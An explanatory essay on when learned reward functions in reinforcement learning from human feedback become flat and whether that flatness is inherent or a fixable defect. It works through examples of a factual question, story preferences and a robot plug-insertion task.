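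Better data can also require more labeling. Sun and colleagues calculate how often a judge labels a pair correctly when answer quality follows a normal distribution. The judge is right 67.5% of the time at one spread of quality and 84.3% of the time at about three times that spread. Judges are therefore most often wrong on the close pairs that could expose a false plateau, so those pairs need repeated votes.

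A plateau can be avoidable without being a defect. For example, a developer may deliberately cap the reward to protect against reward hacking.

### The relational argument

The same reward can guide one policy well and give another almost no gradient, because different policies produce different answers. Razin and colleagues conclude that a faithful evaluation of a reward model must account for the policy. One could go further and argue that a reward is flat only relative to a policy.

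That stronger conclusion is false for an exactly constant reward, which gives every policy a zero gradient if each answer is scored on its own. Only a constant reward does this, because if any two answers have different rewards, a policy that produces each of them half the time gets a gradient of 0.25 times the difference. A plateau is also, by definition, a property of the reward function alone. The relational argument is therefore better understood as an argument about harm.

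How much harm a flat reward does also depends on the training method. In the earlier example, where only A earns a reward of 3 and the policy writes it once in a thousand answers, the ordinary gradient for A's score is 0.003. Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities, would use 2.997 instead. Razin and colleagues note that this method can in theory overcome the flatness, but for a language model it would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. When training relies on samples, the policy would also still have to generate A.

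A developer can avoid gradients by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. Such a model can therefore be nearly flat and still pick the best of the sampled answers, as long as the computer can distinguish the rewards.

### The faithful argument

1. Some goals have only two levels, success and failure.
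2. A reward should match the goal.
3. A reward with intermediate values would therefore misstate such a goal.
4. If a policy fails to learn from the two-valued reward, the difficulty lies in exploration and not in the reward.

Song and colleagues accept that two-level goals exist, and give proving the Pythagorean theorem as an example. But people may prefer a proof with a small gap to nonsense, or a clear proof to a confusing one. If they do, the goal has more than two levels and the argument doesn't apply to it.

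Requiring a reward to match the goal overlooks its use in training the policy. In the discussion below the essay *Reward Function Design*, a commenter separates two roles of a reward: determining what counts as success and providing evidence of whether it has occurred. The essay's author replies that a reward function is whatever fills the reward slot in the algorithm. This definition leaves open both whether a reward matches the programmer's goal and whether it trains a good policy. In the Pythia experiment, some learned rewards improved the policy faster at first than the true reward did, but they stopped helping sooner.

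Potential-based shaping can reward progress without changing which policies are optimal, but it needs intermediate steps. If a whole answer counts as one step, every answer to a prompt starts from the same state and ends in a state with zero potential. Shaping then adds the same number to each answer's reward, so it can't break a tie.

The premise about exploration is only partly right, because training stalled in the 2023 digit-classification experiment even with exact gradients. A defender can reply that supervised fine-tuning can train the model, so the reward only has to match the goal.

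### A question with one right answer

When a prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, only success or failure matters. Suppose judges all prefer "Wellington" to any wrong answer and declare a tie between any two wrong answers. A two-valued reward then fits the data best, and only the size of the gap between the two values is undetermined. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but warn that this works only for a narrow set of problems, such as those where only success or failure matters.

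Without that instruction, judges may have to choose between two right answers. If 60% prefer a full sentence to the bare name, the Bradley–Terry model learns a reward margin of 0.41 between them. This margin removes the plateau only by rewarding a style of phrasing.

Whether the two-valued reward harms the policy depends on how often the policy is right. With a gap of 1, the gradient is 0.21 if the policy answers correctly 30% of the time and about 0.0001 if it does so once in 10,000 attempts. A developer might try to help by giving partial credit to "Auckland", a city in the right country. The table shows the final policy when training uses a KL penalty of weight 0.5 and runs to its optimum. (This calculation does not come from a published paper.)

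| Answer | Starting policy | Reward 1 for Wellington, 0 otherwise | Same, but 0.5 for Auckland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellington | 30% | 76% | 56% |
| Auckland | 60% | 21% | 41% |
| Sydney | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The partial credit makes the final policy much less accurate, so the faithful argument against it is correct here. If the policy almost never writes "Wellington", showing it the right answer is a better remedy than partial credit.

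### An open-ended story

Stories differ in quality by degrees, so a two-valued reward would misrepresent what readers want. Suppose the policy writes two competent stories and 60% of readers prefer one of them. A dataset with one vote per pair can't rule out equal rewards for the two stories, as the argument that flatness is inherent predicts. Repeated votes could, but it would take about 190 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

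Training may flatten the reward further if most pairs contrast a competent story with an incoherent one. This added flatness is a defect, because the developer could collect comparisons between competent stories or ask readers to rate how much better one story is than another. The plateau hinders a policy that already writes competent stories, but a policy that still writes incoherent ones can learn from the jump in reward between incoherent and competent stories.

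A plateau can also arise because readers have different tastes. If half of them strongly prefer a sad ending and half a happy one, the Bradley–Terry model gives both endings the same reward, although no reader is indifferent. Collecting more votes or changing the output function will not break the tie, but the developer could let the reward depend on who is reading. Without that information, the tie at least doesn't push the policy toward one ending. Song and colleagues want rewards for open-ended prompts to encourage this kind of diversity.

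### A robot that has never been near its goal

Suppose a robot arm has to push a plug into a socket, but every recorded attempt stays far from the socket. If people compare pairs of clips only by whether each contains a success, they call every pair a tie, and the best-fitting reward is constant over everything the robot has done. If they judge whether the arm made progress, the same clips can give the reward a slope. The reward is therefore flat in this region because of the question people were asked, which the developer can change.

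No clips show the arm close to the socket, so the data don't constrain the reward there. The learned reward might keep rising, level off or peak in the wrong place. A plateau near the socket is harmless while the arm is far away, but it could stop progress once the arm gets close.

The goal itself has two levels, since the plug is either in the socket or not. If a developer wrote a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, exploration would be the main difficulty, consistent with the faithful argument. But a learned reward model that has never received an example of success may also score a connected plug and a dangling one the same. The arm could then insert the plug by chance and learn nothing from it. To prevent this, the developer could start some attempts with the plug already next to the socket and ask people to compare the successes with the near misses.
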